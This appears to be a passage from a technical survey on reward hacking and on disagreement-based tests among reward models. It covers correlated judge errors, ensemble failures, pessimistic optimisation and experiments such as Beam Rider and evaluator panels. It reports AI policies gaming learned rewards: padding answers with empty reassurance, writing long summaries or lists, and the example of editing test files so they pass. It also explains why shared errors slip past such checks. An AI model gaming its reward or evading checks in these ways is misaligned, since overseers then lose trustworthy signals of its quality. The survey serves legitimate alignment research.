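$$r_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,a).$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the answer. The offset $b_j$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it can't change which answer scores highest. The error $e_j$ depends on the answer and averages zero over the answers that the system being judged might produce. A tendency to overrate long answers is part of $e_j$, even if every judge has it.

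Assume that each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The sum of the errors has $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances of average size $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J} + \frac{(J-1)\,\rho\sigma^2}{J}.$$

Averaging over more judges cancels the errors that differ between them, which shrinks the first term, but it leaves the errors they share, so the second term approaches $\rho\sigma^2$.

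Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the mean squared distance of the judges' scores from their average. Subtracting the average removes the true quality, and also removes any error that all the judges share. If the judges have the same offset, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$, so for judges of a given accuracy, less disagreement means a larger error in the average. The table shows this for panels of four judges.

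| Panel of four | Error variance of each judge | Correlation | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Shared errors | 1 | 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| Accurate judges | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The second panel has a tenth of the first panel's disagreement, but its average has almost four times the error variance. Trusting the panel with less disagreement would therefore mean choosing the worse of these two. Distrusting agreement doesn't work either, because the third panel has exactly as much disagreement as the second, but its average has 1/37 of the error variance.

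### The identification limit

We might hope that some cleverer statistic of the scores could tell the second panel from the third. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions or outside evidence, and the proof takes one line. Choose any function $h(x,a)$ that averages zero over the possible answers. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

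$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j.$$

The scores have not changed, so neither has any statistic calculated from them, including their disagreement. But the error of the average has changed from $\bar e$ to $\bar e - h$. Since $h$ was arbitrary, the scores are compatible with any shared error.

For example, suppose four judges score one answer 9, 9, 8 and 10, and a second answer 5, 5, 6 and 4. The true qualities could be 9 and 5, in which case the averages are exactly right. They could also be 5 and 9, in which case every judge overrates the first answer by between 3 and 5 points and underrates the second by as much. The scores don't favour either account. (Here $h$ is −4 for the first answer and +4 for the second.)

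### Shared errors in a reward posterior

If every sample in a reward posterior overvalues a policy by the same amount $h$, this shared error raises the policy's mean and 5% lower bound by $h$ and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. An agent trained on the mean is then more likely to choose the policy, and the flagging rule is less likely to flag it.

A small error shared by every reward sample would have hidden No-Op in Beam Rider, where its bound was −1,557.1 and it survived for 99,994 steps. An undeserved bonus of 0.016 per step, given to all the policies by every sample, would have been enough. That is less than policy D's mean reward of 0.019 per step. Episode length amplifies a shared error just as it amplifies disagreement, so No-Op's bound would have risen by about 1,600, to just above that of policy A, the lowest of the trusted policies. The rule would then have passed No-Op,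 although the samples disagreed about it as much as before.

However, a posterior uses more than a set of scores. The human rankings are outside evidence, at least about the demonstrations, and the prior and the likelihood are further assumptions of the kind the proof allows. If those assumptions are correct, the true reward is distributed like one more reward sample. The errors of any two samples then have a correlation of 0.5, because each error is the sample's own deviation from the mean minus the true reward's deviation, which both errors share. With many samples, both formulas above give $\sigma^2/2$ at that correlation, so the disagreement correctly measures the error of the average.

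A Bayesian can therefore accept the identification limit and still defend the test. But the test is unreliable when the samples' errors are more correlated than the model implies. At a correlation of 0.9, with many samples, the error variance of the average is nine times the expected disagreement, and no calculation on the samples alone would reveal this. Bayesian REX could have such shared errors because all of its reward samples rely on the same 12 demonstrations, the same model of how people rank them and the same 64 features. Anything the features omit is missing from every sample.

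### Choosing the best of K answers

A shared error does more damage when something searches for it. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple kind of search, in which a system generates $K$ answers and keeps the one with the highest average score $R$. This favours answers that are good and also answers that the judges overrate. They bound the expected overstatement for the chosen answer $a^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,a^*) - q(x,a^*)] \le \bar b(x) + \sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

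Here $\bar b$ is the average offset and $v$ limits the size of the average error. If the errors are Gaussian, $v$ is $\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)$.

The chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest error among the $K$ answers, so it is enough to bound that. Write $z_k$ for the average error on answer $k$. For any $\lambda > 0$, the exponential of $\lambda$ times the largest $z_k$ is at most the sum of all the $e^{\lambda z_k}$, and each of these has an expected value of at most $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ by assumption. Taking logarithms gives

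$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2},$$

which is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$. Similar reasoning shows that the expected loss in true quality, compared with the best of the $K$ answers, is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

With Gaussian errors, no offset and 32 answers, the bound on overstatement is 1.32 for the four judges with separate errors and 2.53 for the four with a correlation of 0.9. Going from 32 answers to 1,024 doubles the logarithm of the number of answers and raises both bounds by about 41%. The bound therefore grows slowly with the amount of search, but the rate depends on the error of the average, which disagreement does not measure.

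The bound assumes that large errors are at least as rare as under a Gaussian with variance $v$. Estimating the variance from data doesn't guarantee this. The errors on different answers don't have to be independent, and the search may adapt to earlier scores, but the assumption must then hold at every step given everything seen so far. Afrin and Shihab point out that the assumption can fail when a policy trains against the judges, since training can move it towards answers where the errors are much larger. That is the usual setting for reward hacking, so the bound covers only a mild version of the problem.

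The bound is also loose. In simulations with Gaussian errors, across 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and $K$, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss in quality never exceeded 12%. These simulations test the mathematics under its own assumptions and are not evidence about real judges.

Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. On the 120 test problems, the full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Its scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers by less. But none of the five alternatives to the plain average, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, picked measurably better answers. The model that generated the answers solved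 only 3% of the problems, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Failures shared by whole ensembles

The formulas don't determine how large the shared errors are in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this in reward models in *Helping or Herding?*, an early and unusually thorough paper on the question. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each pretrained model on the reward data five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The three tasks were writing helpful replies, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles without adding false claims.

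On held-out data of the same kind as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on other outputs. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both helpful replies and Reddit summaries. Training a policy on one of the reward models increased the disagreement further. This is encouraging for the test because it shows that reward functions with similar accuracy can still differ in ways that matter once something optimises against them.

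But some exploits got past the whole ensemble. Policies trained on the average score of five differently pretrained models developed habits that were rare or much weaker in the training data:

- About half of the helpful replies turned into lists, compared with roughly 8% in the training data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled.
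- News summaries became short and left out numbers, which makes false claims less likely but also makes a summary less useful.

Policies trained on single members of the ensemble showed the same behaviours, although for lists only three of the five reached about 50%. This is indirect evidence about disagreement, because two reward models can both score long summaries higher and still differ considerably in how much reward they give them. A lower bound would reflect that difference.

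Length and lists also seem to be different kinds of shared error. In the Reddit data, people slightly preferred longer summaries. A posterior fitted to those data could assign high probability to length being good, and would then extrapolate with the same confidence to summaries twice as long. Lists, however, were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so there was no similar preference to learn. A posterior with a broad prior might have left the value of lists uncertain. If so, proper sampling would have revealed an ambiguity that training five separate networks did not.

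Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this is because ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. In a linear model such as Bayesian REX, the spread of predicted rewards can keep growing far from the data. But every reward sample uses features from the same trained network, which can misrepresent unfamiliar images.

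### How far more diverse models help

One reply is to build the ensemble from models that differ more. The study offers some support for this. It compared ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in their later training on reward data. For Reddit summaries, the researchers used the largest reward models to choose among candidate outputs, and a still larger reward model compared the chosen outputs with those of the original policy. The chosen output won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that didn't. The gain over a single reward model was therefore more than twice as large when pretraining differed. The larger reward model had learned from the same data, which may have inflated all three figures, but a separately trained language model also favoured ensembles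 over single reward models.

Pretraining the reward models differently also made reward hacking rarer when policies trained on the ensemble. As measured by the larger reward model, quality fell during training only with ensembles of the smallest reward models. But the lists, long summaries and missing numbers all came from policies trained on the more diverse ensembles, whose members were pretrained differently.

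Those members still shared an architecture and a source of pretraining text. Models from different companies should differ more, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much that helps. He asked nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The main test used 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

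The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Dividing the number of judges by $1 + (J-1)\rho$ gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

This rearranges the earlier variance formula. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent voters with the same individual error rates.

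Choosing judges from different families hardly reduced the correlation. It averaged 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the original nine judges had provided. On RewardBench, whose pairwise comparisons are closer to what reward models do, the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5.

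These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Many of Kohli's items are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are reasonable minority readings. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges did slightly better and were worth 2.67 independent votes. People aren't independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

His results also suggest that disagreement is a useful warning sign when nothing is selecting for its absence. The nine judges disagreed on 681 items, and the majority was wrong on 36.9% of them. These items accounted for about 250 of the roughly 280 mistakes, although flagging every disagreement would have flagged two thirds of all the items. On the 319 items where the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time, so treating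 unanimity as proof would be a serious mistake. An optimiser could exploit these unanimous mistakes, about 29 in total, without being flagged.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found overlapping errors, in a study of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per multiple-choice question, two models that both answered wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly longer lists of options, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. The models needn't be alike internally for this to happen, since some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys contain mistakes, but the cause makes little difference to a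 test based on disagreement.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more of their errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and, on the second leaderboard, for architecture too. Better reward models may therefore not make the test work better. They would make fewer mistakes overall, but the test might miss a larger share of those that remain.

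### Intricate and simple hacks

*Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (Millidge, 2025) draws a distinction that may help predict which exploits an ensemble will disagree about. A high-complexity hack is an intricate strategy that works in only one place. Millidge's example is a peculiar sequence of movements in an Atari game that makes the emulator malfunction and award a huge score. A low-complexity hack is simple and works in many places, such as finding the file that contains a program's tests and editing it so that they always pass. Complexity here is relative to the behaviour the designer wanted.

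Millidge expects ensembles to help with intricate hacks, which he compares to overfitting, and thinks simple ones are much harder to prevent. He says that he hasn't tested these ideas. Applied to learned rewards, the guess would be that an intricate hack depends on the quirks of one reward model, so the others will score it differently, while a simple hack exploits a pattern that all of them have learned. (His own two examples don't quite fit, because the error in each is in the game or the test suite, and every reward model that relies on the resulting score would inherit it.)

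The ensemble failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found are consistent with this guess. Writing more, copying more and leaving out numbers are all simple strategies that work on almost any input. Beam Rider is a clear counterexample, because doing nothing is as simple as a policy can be, yet the reward samples disagreed enormously about it.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one with a deliberate flaw, covering 13 types of flaw. Removing appropriate caveats is a very simple hack, but the models disagreed widely on it. The best preferred the good answer in 77% of pairs and the worst in only 21%. For one type of false authority, the rates ranged from 34% to 98%. One type of broken reasoning was closer to a shared failure, since even the best model preferred the flawed answer in 21% of pairs.

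These rates don't show whether the models failed on the same pairs. For that type of broken reasoning, the share of pairs that fooled all eight could be anything from zero to 21%, and it would be about 0.03% if the failures were independent. The eight models also differ in size, origin and training data, so they should disagree more than an ensemble trained on one dataset. And most of the flawed answers came from a language model instructed to write them, whereas an optimiser would have selected for flaws that the reward models miss. The results count against the idea that simple hacks generally fool every reward model, but they are weak evidence of how often a hack fools all of them.

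An exploit's complexity is also becoming harder to judge. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that exploits now take more steps and that the steps are more complicated. A long exploit may still follow a simple plan that works in many settings, and counting its steps would then misclassify it.

Whether reward models disagree about an exploit seems to depend more on what the training data show about it than on how complex it is. Idling and writing at length are both simple exploits. The Beam Rider demonstrations left the value of survival uncertain, so the reward samples disagreed about idling. The Reddit comparisons slightly favoured length, and a whole ensemble learned to reward it. Lists are the exception, because most of the reward models learned to favour them without any clear reason in the data.

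## The case for optimising against the whole posterior, and what optimisation does to the signal

A test that flags a finished policy does so after the training has been paid for, and its result doesn't help much in training a better policy. Several of the people who developed the test, including Brown and Niekum, have also tried using reward uncertainty earlier, as part of the objective that the policy maximises. A policy that would be disastrous under a plausible reward function then scores badly during training, and the optimiser moves away from it. This is a sensible way to choose policies, but it is less clear what the test can still detect afterwards.

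### Treating a designed reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) starts from a hand-written reward function. The designer has certain environments in mind, tries reward functions there, and keeps one that produces good behaviour. The reward is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in those environments, but poor evidence about anything that doesn't occur in them.

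They turn this into a likelihood. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w$ the true weights, and $\Phi_{\tilde w}$ the feature counts that a policy trained on $\tilde w$ achieves in the training environment. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w^\top \Phi_{\tilde w}}.$$

A designer is exponentially more likely to write a reward function if the behaviour it produces scores well under the true one. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights, as it does for demonstrations or comparisons. (The expensive part is the normalising constant, which sums over all the reward functions that the designer could have written.)

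In their main example, a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer's maps contain no lava, but the maps the robot later runs on do. Since no policy could enter lava during training, the lava count in $\Phi_{\tilde w}$ is zero whatever reward the designer wrote. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the likelihood, so its posterior equals its prior.

Suppose each step on dirt has a reward of −1, and the robot can take either four steps on dirt and two on lava, or a detour of ten steps on dirt. If the reward for each step on lava is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, the direct route has an average value of −4 but could be worth as little as −24. The detour is always worth −10. A planner that maximises the average value crosses the lava, while one that maximises the worst plausible value goes round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the second kind of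 planner, with the worst value taken over a set of reward samples. Their robot entered lava far less often than one that planned with the written reward as given.

A second version of the experiment is closer to reward hacking. The robot identifies terrain with two sensors, which always agree on the training maps. On the new maps, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. The designer could have meant the reward to depend on either sensor, because both explain the training behaviour equally well. This ambiguity is much like the earlier one between points and survival time. A robot that follows the written reward may head for the lava, but a worst-case planner prefers states that both sensors identify as the target.

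The planner would take the same detour around harmless moss, or around something the designer would have liked very much, as it takes around lava, because the posterior for each is only the prior. That may be acceptable for a robot in unfamiliar terrain, where a short detour does little harm. It is harder to accept when the unfamiliar option is the reason for using a learned policy.

### Trading the average against the tail

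Pure worst-case planning gives the average no weight at all. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) proposed a compromise in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, which chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[J(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_p\big[J(\pi,R)\big].$$

At $\lambda = 1$ only the mean counts, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the worst fraction $p$ of reward functions does.

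The honest and suspect policies from the earlier example with ten reward samples show how the choice depends on $\lambda$, with $p$ at 20%.

| Weight on the mean, λ | Honest | Suspect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | −13.00 | Honest |
| 0.5 | 5.35 | −1.80 | Honest |
| 0.9 | 6.03 | 7.16 | Suspect |
| 1 | 6.20 | 9.40 | Suspect |

The choice switches at a weight of about 0.85. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how much average performance the user would give up for protection against being wrong, which the data don't determine.

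The result changes if the optimiser can also mix the two policies. Suppose it runs the suspect policy on one occasion in twenty and the honest one the rest of the time. Under the tenth reward sample, where the suspect policy scores −40 and the honest one 8, the mixture still scores 5.6. Under the first sample, which is the honest policy's worst, the mixture scores 4.55 instead of 4. The mean rises from 6.2 to 6.36 and the 20% CVaR from 4.5 to 5.0, so the mixture beats the honest policy at every value of $\lambda$, including zero. Optimising this objective limits how much of the suspect behaviour the policy uses, but doesn't exclude it.

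The flagging rule would also pass the mixture, because with the honest policy as the trusted one, the mixture has both a higher mean and a higher 5% lower bound. This illustrates a general problem with testing a policy on the quantity it was trained to maximise. Training against the tail removes exploits that some reward samples score very low and leaves those that hardly any sample scores low, either because they are harmless or because the samples share an error. A good lower bound is therefore much weaker evidence for such a policy than for one trained without reference to the posterior.

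On small problems, Brown, Niekum and Petrik find the best policy exactly with a linear program. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed et al., 2021) adapts the approach to neural-network policies. At each update, its algorithm scores the current policy under every reward sample and finds the tail of samples where the policy scores worst. It then trains the policy on a weighted average of the reward functions, with weight $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/p$ on each one in the tail and $\lambda$ on each of the others. With ten samples, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p = 0.2$, the two worst reward functions each get 30% of the total weight and the other eight get 5% each. When the policy improves under those two, others may take their place in the tail.

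The objective can also measure a policy's value relative to the demonstrator's, so that a reward function counts as bad for a policy only if the policy does worse than the demonstrator under it. This is close to the definition of reward hacking that compares a policy with a reference policy.

### Regret from avoiding uncertainty

Petrik later co-wrote a criticism of penalising uncertainty. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2024) studies a one-step problem in which an agent must choose among several actions using only logged data. The usual pessimistic method picks the action with the highest lower bound on its expected reward.

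They argue that this is the wrong thing to maximise if the goal is low regret, which is the loss compared with the best available action. Suppose one action is worth 0 under every reward sample, and another is worth 10 under 90% of them and −1 under the rest. The 5% lower bounds are 0 and −1, so a pessimist picks the first action. That choice has a regret of 10 with probability 0.9, whereas the regret from picking the second action is never more than 1. Petrik and colleagues prove that penalising uncertainty is guaranteed to increase regret even in some very simple problems, because an uncertain action may have a large upside.

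This is the loss that Brown and Niekum bounded before the Atari experiments switched to values, so the criticism applies to the value-based tests but not to the original bound. It is also less damaging to the mean-CVaR objective than to a pure lower bound, because with half the weight on the mean, the uncertain action in the example scores about 4 and the safe one scores 0.

How much the criticism matters depends on the standard a policy is judged against. If the standard is the best possible policy, missing an opportunity is as bad as an equally large loss. But someone worried about reward hacking usually wants to avoid doing worse than a reference policy, and by that standard a missed opportunity doesn't count as hacking. Pessimistic optimisation still loses value whenever it avoids an unfamiliar behaviour that would have been good.

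### Penalising disagreement between reward models

For language models, researchers usually replace the posterior with a small ensemble. An early test was *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), in which Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

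These rules can disagree about quite simple cases, as three invented answers show.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.00 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, −1 | 3.8 | −1 | 0.92 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 9 | 4.2 | 3 | 1.32 |

Answer B has the pattern that Brown and colleagues look for, a high mean with one very low score, and both conservative rules reject it. Answer C scores at least as high as A with every reward model, but the variance penalty puts it well below A because variance treats unusually high scores the same way as unusually low ones. The minimum and CVaR don't penalise unusually high scores.

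Coste and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. It labelled the training comparisons and scored the results, so they could see when the ensemble's score rose while the gold score fell. When they selected the best of many answers, the two conservative rules almost eliminated that decline and improved the final gold score by up to 70%. When they trained a policy by reinforcement learning, the rules reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it. The results held when they made 25% of the labels wrong.

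This is good evidence that reward models trained on limited data make different mistakes, and that penalising disagreement helps with those mistakes. The setup leaves out some of the harder cases, though. The labels came from the same gold model that judged the answers, so they did not differ systematically from what counted as good. Human raters may consistently favour long or confident answers, and every reward model can learn that preference from them, as Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles did with long summaries.

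A more recent comparison is less favourable to the conservative rules. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained four small reward models with different random seeds, combined them by the same three rules, and trained policies on the resulting ensembles. They compared the ensembles with their own method, which copies some of a network's layers into several "experts", trains them, and merges them back into one reward model. With enough experts active during training, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores than any of the three ensembles. Its gold scores also fell after peaking, so some exploitation remained.

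Fu and Xue also measured how often each method preferred the better of two answers. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, a single reward model was right 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The mean of four reward models was right 55.0% of the time, the minimum 54.8%, and the variance-penalised mean 54.6%. Averaging therefore accounted for the whole gain on these pairs, and using the disagreement between models added nothing. A penalty should matter most on answers from a policy trained to exploit the reward models, but few of these answers came from one. For the policies they trained, Fu and Xue measured learned and gold rewards, win rates and cost, but not how much the reward models disagreed.

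### Rejecting unfamiliar answers

It's possible to be pessimistic with only one reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate how unfamiliar an answer is and subtract a penalty from its reward. They take the features that the reward model computes in an intermediate layer, and train a second network to predict them from the text. The training examples are ordinary answers that the language model generated for school mathematics problems, with no labels of which were correct. If the second network predicts the features badly for a new answer, the answer is probably unlike those it was trained on. With $\alpha(x,y)$ for the squared prediction error on answer $y$ to problem $x$, the adjusted score is

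$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y).$$

They tested it by generating up to 512 answers per problem with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and selecting the one with the highest score. When they used the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of answers increased. The table gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at 512 answers.

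| Problems | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

At 512 answers, the penalty raises accuracy on GSM8K by almost ten percentage points. It also helps on the two other sets, which contain problems unlike those used to train the second network.

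The method in the middle column ignores the reward and chooses the most familiar answer. Surprisingly, this works almost as well as using reward and familiarity together on GSM8K, and better on the other two sets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing familiar answers, and little from the reward model. A familiar answer to a mathematics problem has a good chance of being right if the language model often solves the problem, but that won't be true of every task.

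Format may also explain part of the gain. The prompt asks for the final number after a particular marker, and Yu and colleagues note that many answers contain the right number without following the instructions. One long, detailed answer about the weight of three people's laundry was wrong and lacked the marker. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty also moved a short, correct answer about hamsters and guinea pigs from 976th to first. But an ordinary check for the marker would also have removed the laundry answer.

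The penalty works only if the second network predicts the reward model's features well for ordinary answers and poorly for all others. Larger versions of the network predicted the features better, but accuracy at 512 answers fell to between 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simplified versions, because the larger ones also predicted the features of unusual answers too well. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network also removed most of the benefit.

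### The cost in lost good answers

Any penalty of this kind will sometimes reject an answer for being unusual rather than wrong. The net gain of 9.6 points on GSM8K could mean the penalty rescued about 10 problems in 100 and lost none, or rescued 20 and lost 10. Yu and colleagues don't count the losses. They do say that using the penalty alone is "slightly conservative" when there are few answers to choose from. They also criticise an earlier method, which keeps the selected answers close to the model's ordinary output, for rejecting good answers that are slightly unusual.

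Their theory gives a partial account of the cost. It treats an answer as a vector of Gaussian features and divides the features into familiar and unfamiliar directions. The true reward depends only on the familiar directions. The learned reward is correct in those and adds an arbitrary amount for the unfamiliar ones. If $v$ is the variance of this spurious part divided by the variance of the true reward, choosing the highest learned reward achieves a fraction

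$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

of the true reward that perfect selection would achieve. With $v = 1$ that is about 71%, and generating more answers doesn't improve it. If the penalty is large enough to offset the spurious reward, the expected loss stays below a fixed amount however many answers there are. The best available reward keeps growing, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of their number, so the loss eventually becomes negligible in comparison.

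Pessimism causes some loss because the best answer may happen to have unfamiliar features, and the penalty lowers its score. But the theory assumes that unfamiliar features never make an answer better, which rules out a proof that is better because of what makes it unusual. The result shows that pessimism causes little loss when novelty has no value, which is the easiest case for pessimism.

Prediction error measures how unusual an answer is, not whether plausible reward functions would score it differently. The experiments support penalising unfamiliar answers, but give no direct evidence that reward functions drawn from a posterior would have disagreed about the answers that the reward model overrated.

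### Beam Rider policies trained on a learned reward

Choosing among ready-made answers is a milder form of optimisation than training a policy against the scores. The Beam Rider comparison by Brown and colleagues is one of the few direct tests of whether the lower bound still gives a warning after such training.

The low-scoring policy with the highest bound in that comparison was the MAP policy, which was trained on the single most probable reward function in the posterior. The table also gives the standard deviation implied by each bound, as a share of the mean.

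| Policy, first 2,000 steps | Mean | 5% lower bound | Spread relative to mean | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the game score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 28% | 2,135.2 |
| MAP policy | 68.1 | 38.1 | 27% | 649.4 |
| Left-right dodging | 28.8 | 10.2 | 39% | 2.2 |

The MAP policy's mean and bound are both almost twice those of the policy trained on the game score. Training on one reward function therefore raised the policy's value under nearly all the reward functions in the posterior. The relative spread hardly changed, so we see no sign of the extra disagreement the test relies on. If the policy trained on the game score were the trusted policy, the MAP policy would easily pass the flagging rule.

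This makes sense if the reward samples have a lot in common. Every sample must fit the same 66 comparisons, and a policy that does much better on what the samples share will do better under all of them. An optimiser can improve its score that way without moving in directions that the data don't constrain. If the shared part overvalues something, such as survival, exploiting it raises the lower bound along with the mean.

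The MAP policy isn't clearly a reward hack, though. The policies trained on the posterior averaged more than 5,500 points over whole games. At its scoring rate over the first 2,000 steps, the MAP policy would need about 17,000 steps to reach that total, which suggests that it scores slowly and survives for a long time, unless it speeds up later. The comparison doesn't include a whole-game score for the policy trained on the game score, so the posterior's ranking, which is wrong for the first 2,000 steps, might be right for complete games.

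The dodging policy has the largest relative spread, as the test would predict. But it had optimised an earlier reward, so the result is little evidence of what happens when a policy optimises the same reward functions that are later used to evaluate it.

In two other games, the bound ranked optimised policies correctly. Brown and colleagues compared policies trained on the posterior with D, the best of the partly trained policies.

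| Game and policy | Mean | 5% lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro, policy D | 526.2 | 192.9 | 199.8 |
| Enduro, trained on the mean reward | 1,206.9 | 547.5 | 496.7 |
| Enduro, MAP policy | 395.2 | 113.3 | 133.6 |
| Space Invaders, policy D | 150.5 | 63.8 | 598.2 |
| Space Invaders, trained on the mean reward | 417.4 | 171.7 | 1,143.7 |
| Space Invaders, MAP policy | 360.2 | 145.0 | 928.0 |

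The posterior can remain reliable under optimisation. When the learned reward is good, a policy trained on it gets a higher bound and also performs better. In both games, however, the mean ranks the policies in the same order as the bound, so these cases don't show that the spread adds any information beyond the mean.

Brown and colleagues also trained agents on an ensemble of five reward networks. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the resulting agent never scored a point, while an agent trained on a single network of the same kind averaged 747. Averaging several reward networks seems able to worsen performance as well as improve it.

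### A panel whose reward kept rising

Language models allow a similar test with more diverse judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without showing it the correct answers. They asked an evaluator model whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the log probability it assigned to "Yes".

At first this raised accuracy from about 30% to more than 90%, close to what the same model achieved when trained with the correct answers. But with much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty reassurance, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and to repeat its final answer many times.

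Rentschler and Roberts then replaced the single evaluator with a panel of four, made up of the model being trained and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy again eventually fell while the reward continued to increase.

They report this run's average reward and accuracy, but not how much the four evaluators disagreed. Their averaging method does limit how large that disagreement could have been. Suppose three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.745, but averaging the logarithms, as they did, and converting back gives only about 0.31. One very low score therefore lowers the reward a lot, so the panel's average was already a fairly pessimistic way of combining scores.

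The highest possible reward is zero, which requires all four evaluators to give "Yes" a probability of 100%. If the average log-probability reaches −0.1, no evaluator's can be below −0.4, so each must give "Yes" a probability of at least 67%. A policy that gets close to the maximum has therefore removed most of the disagreement. How much the actual run removed depends on the reward it reached. But Rentschler and Roberts describe the final solutions as templates that most of the evaluators endorsed, which fits a shared weakness much better than an exploit of one model's quirks.

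The judges here were more varied than those in Coste and colleagues' experiment, and the policy trained against them for longer. The judges were also general language models answering a question, and hadn't been trained on comparisons. Small models of this kind may all tend to agree with whatever the text asserts, which would be enough to make a panel of them fail.

### Disagreement measured during hacking

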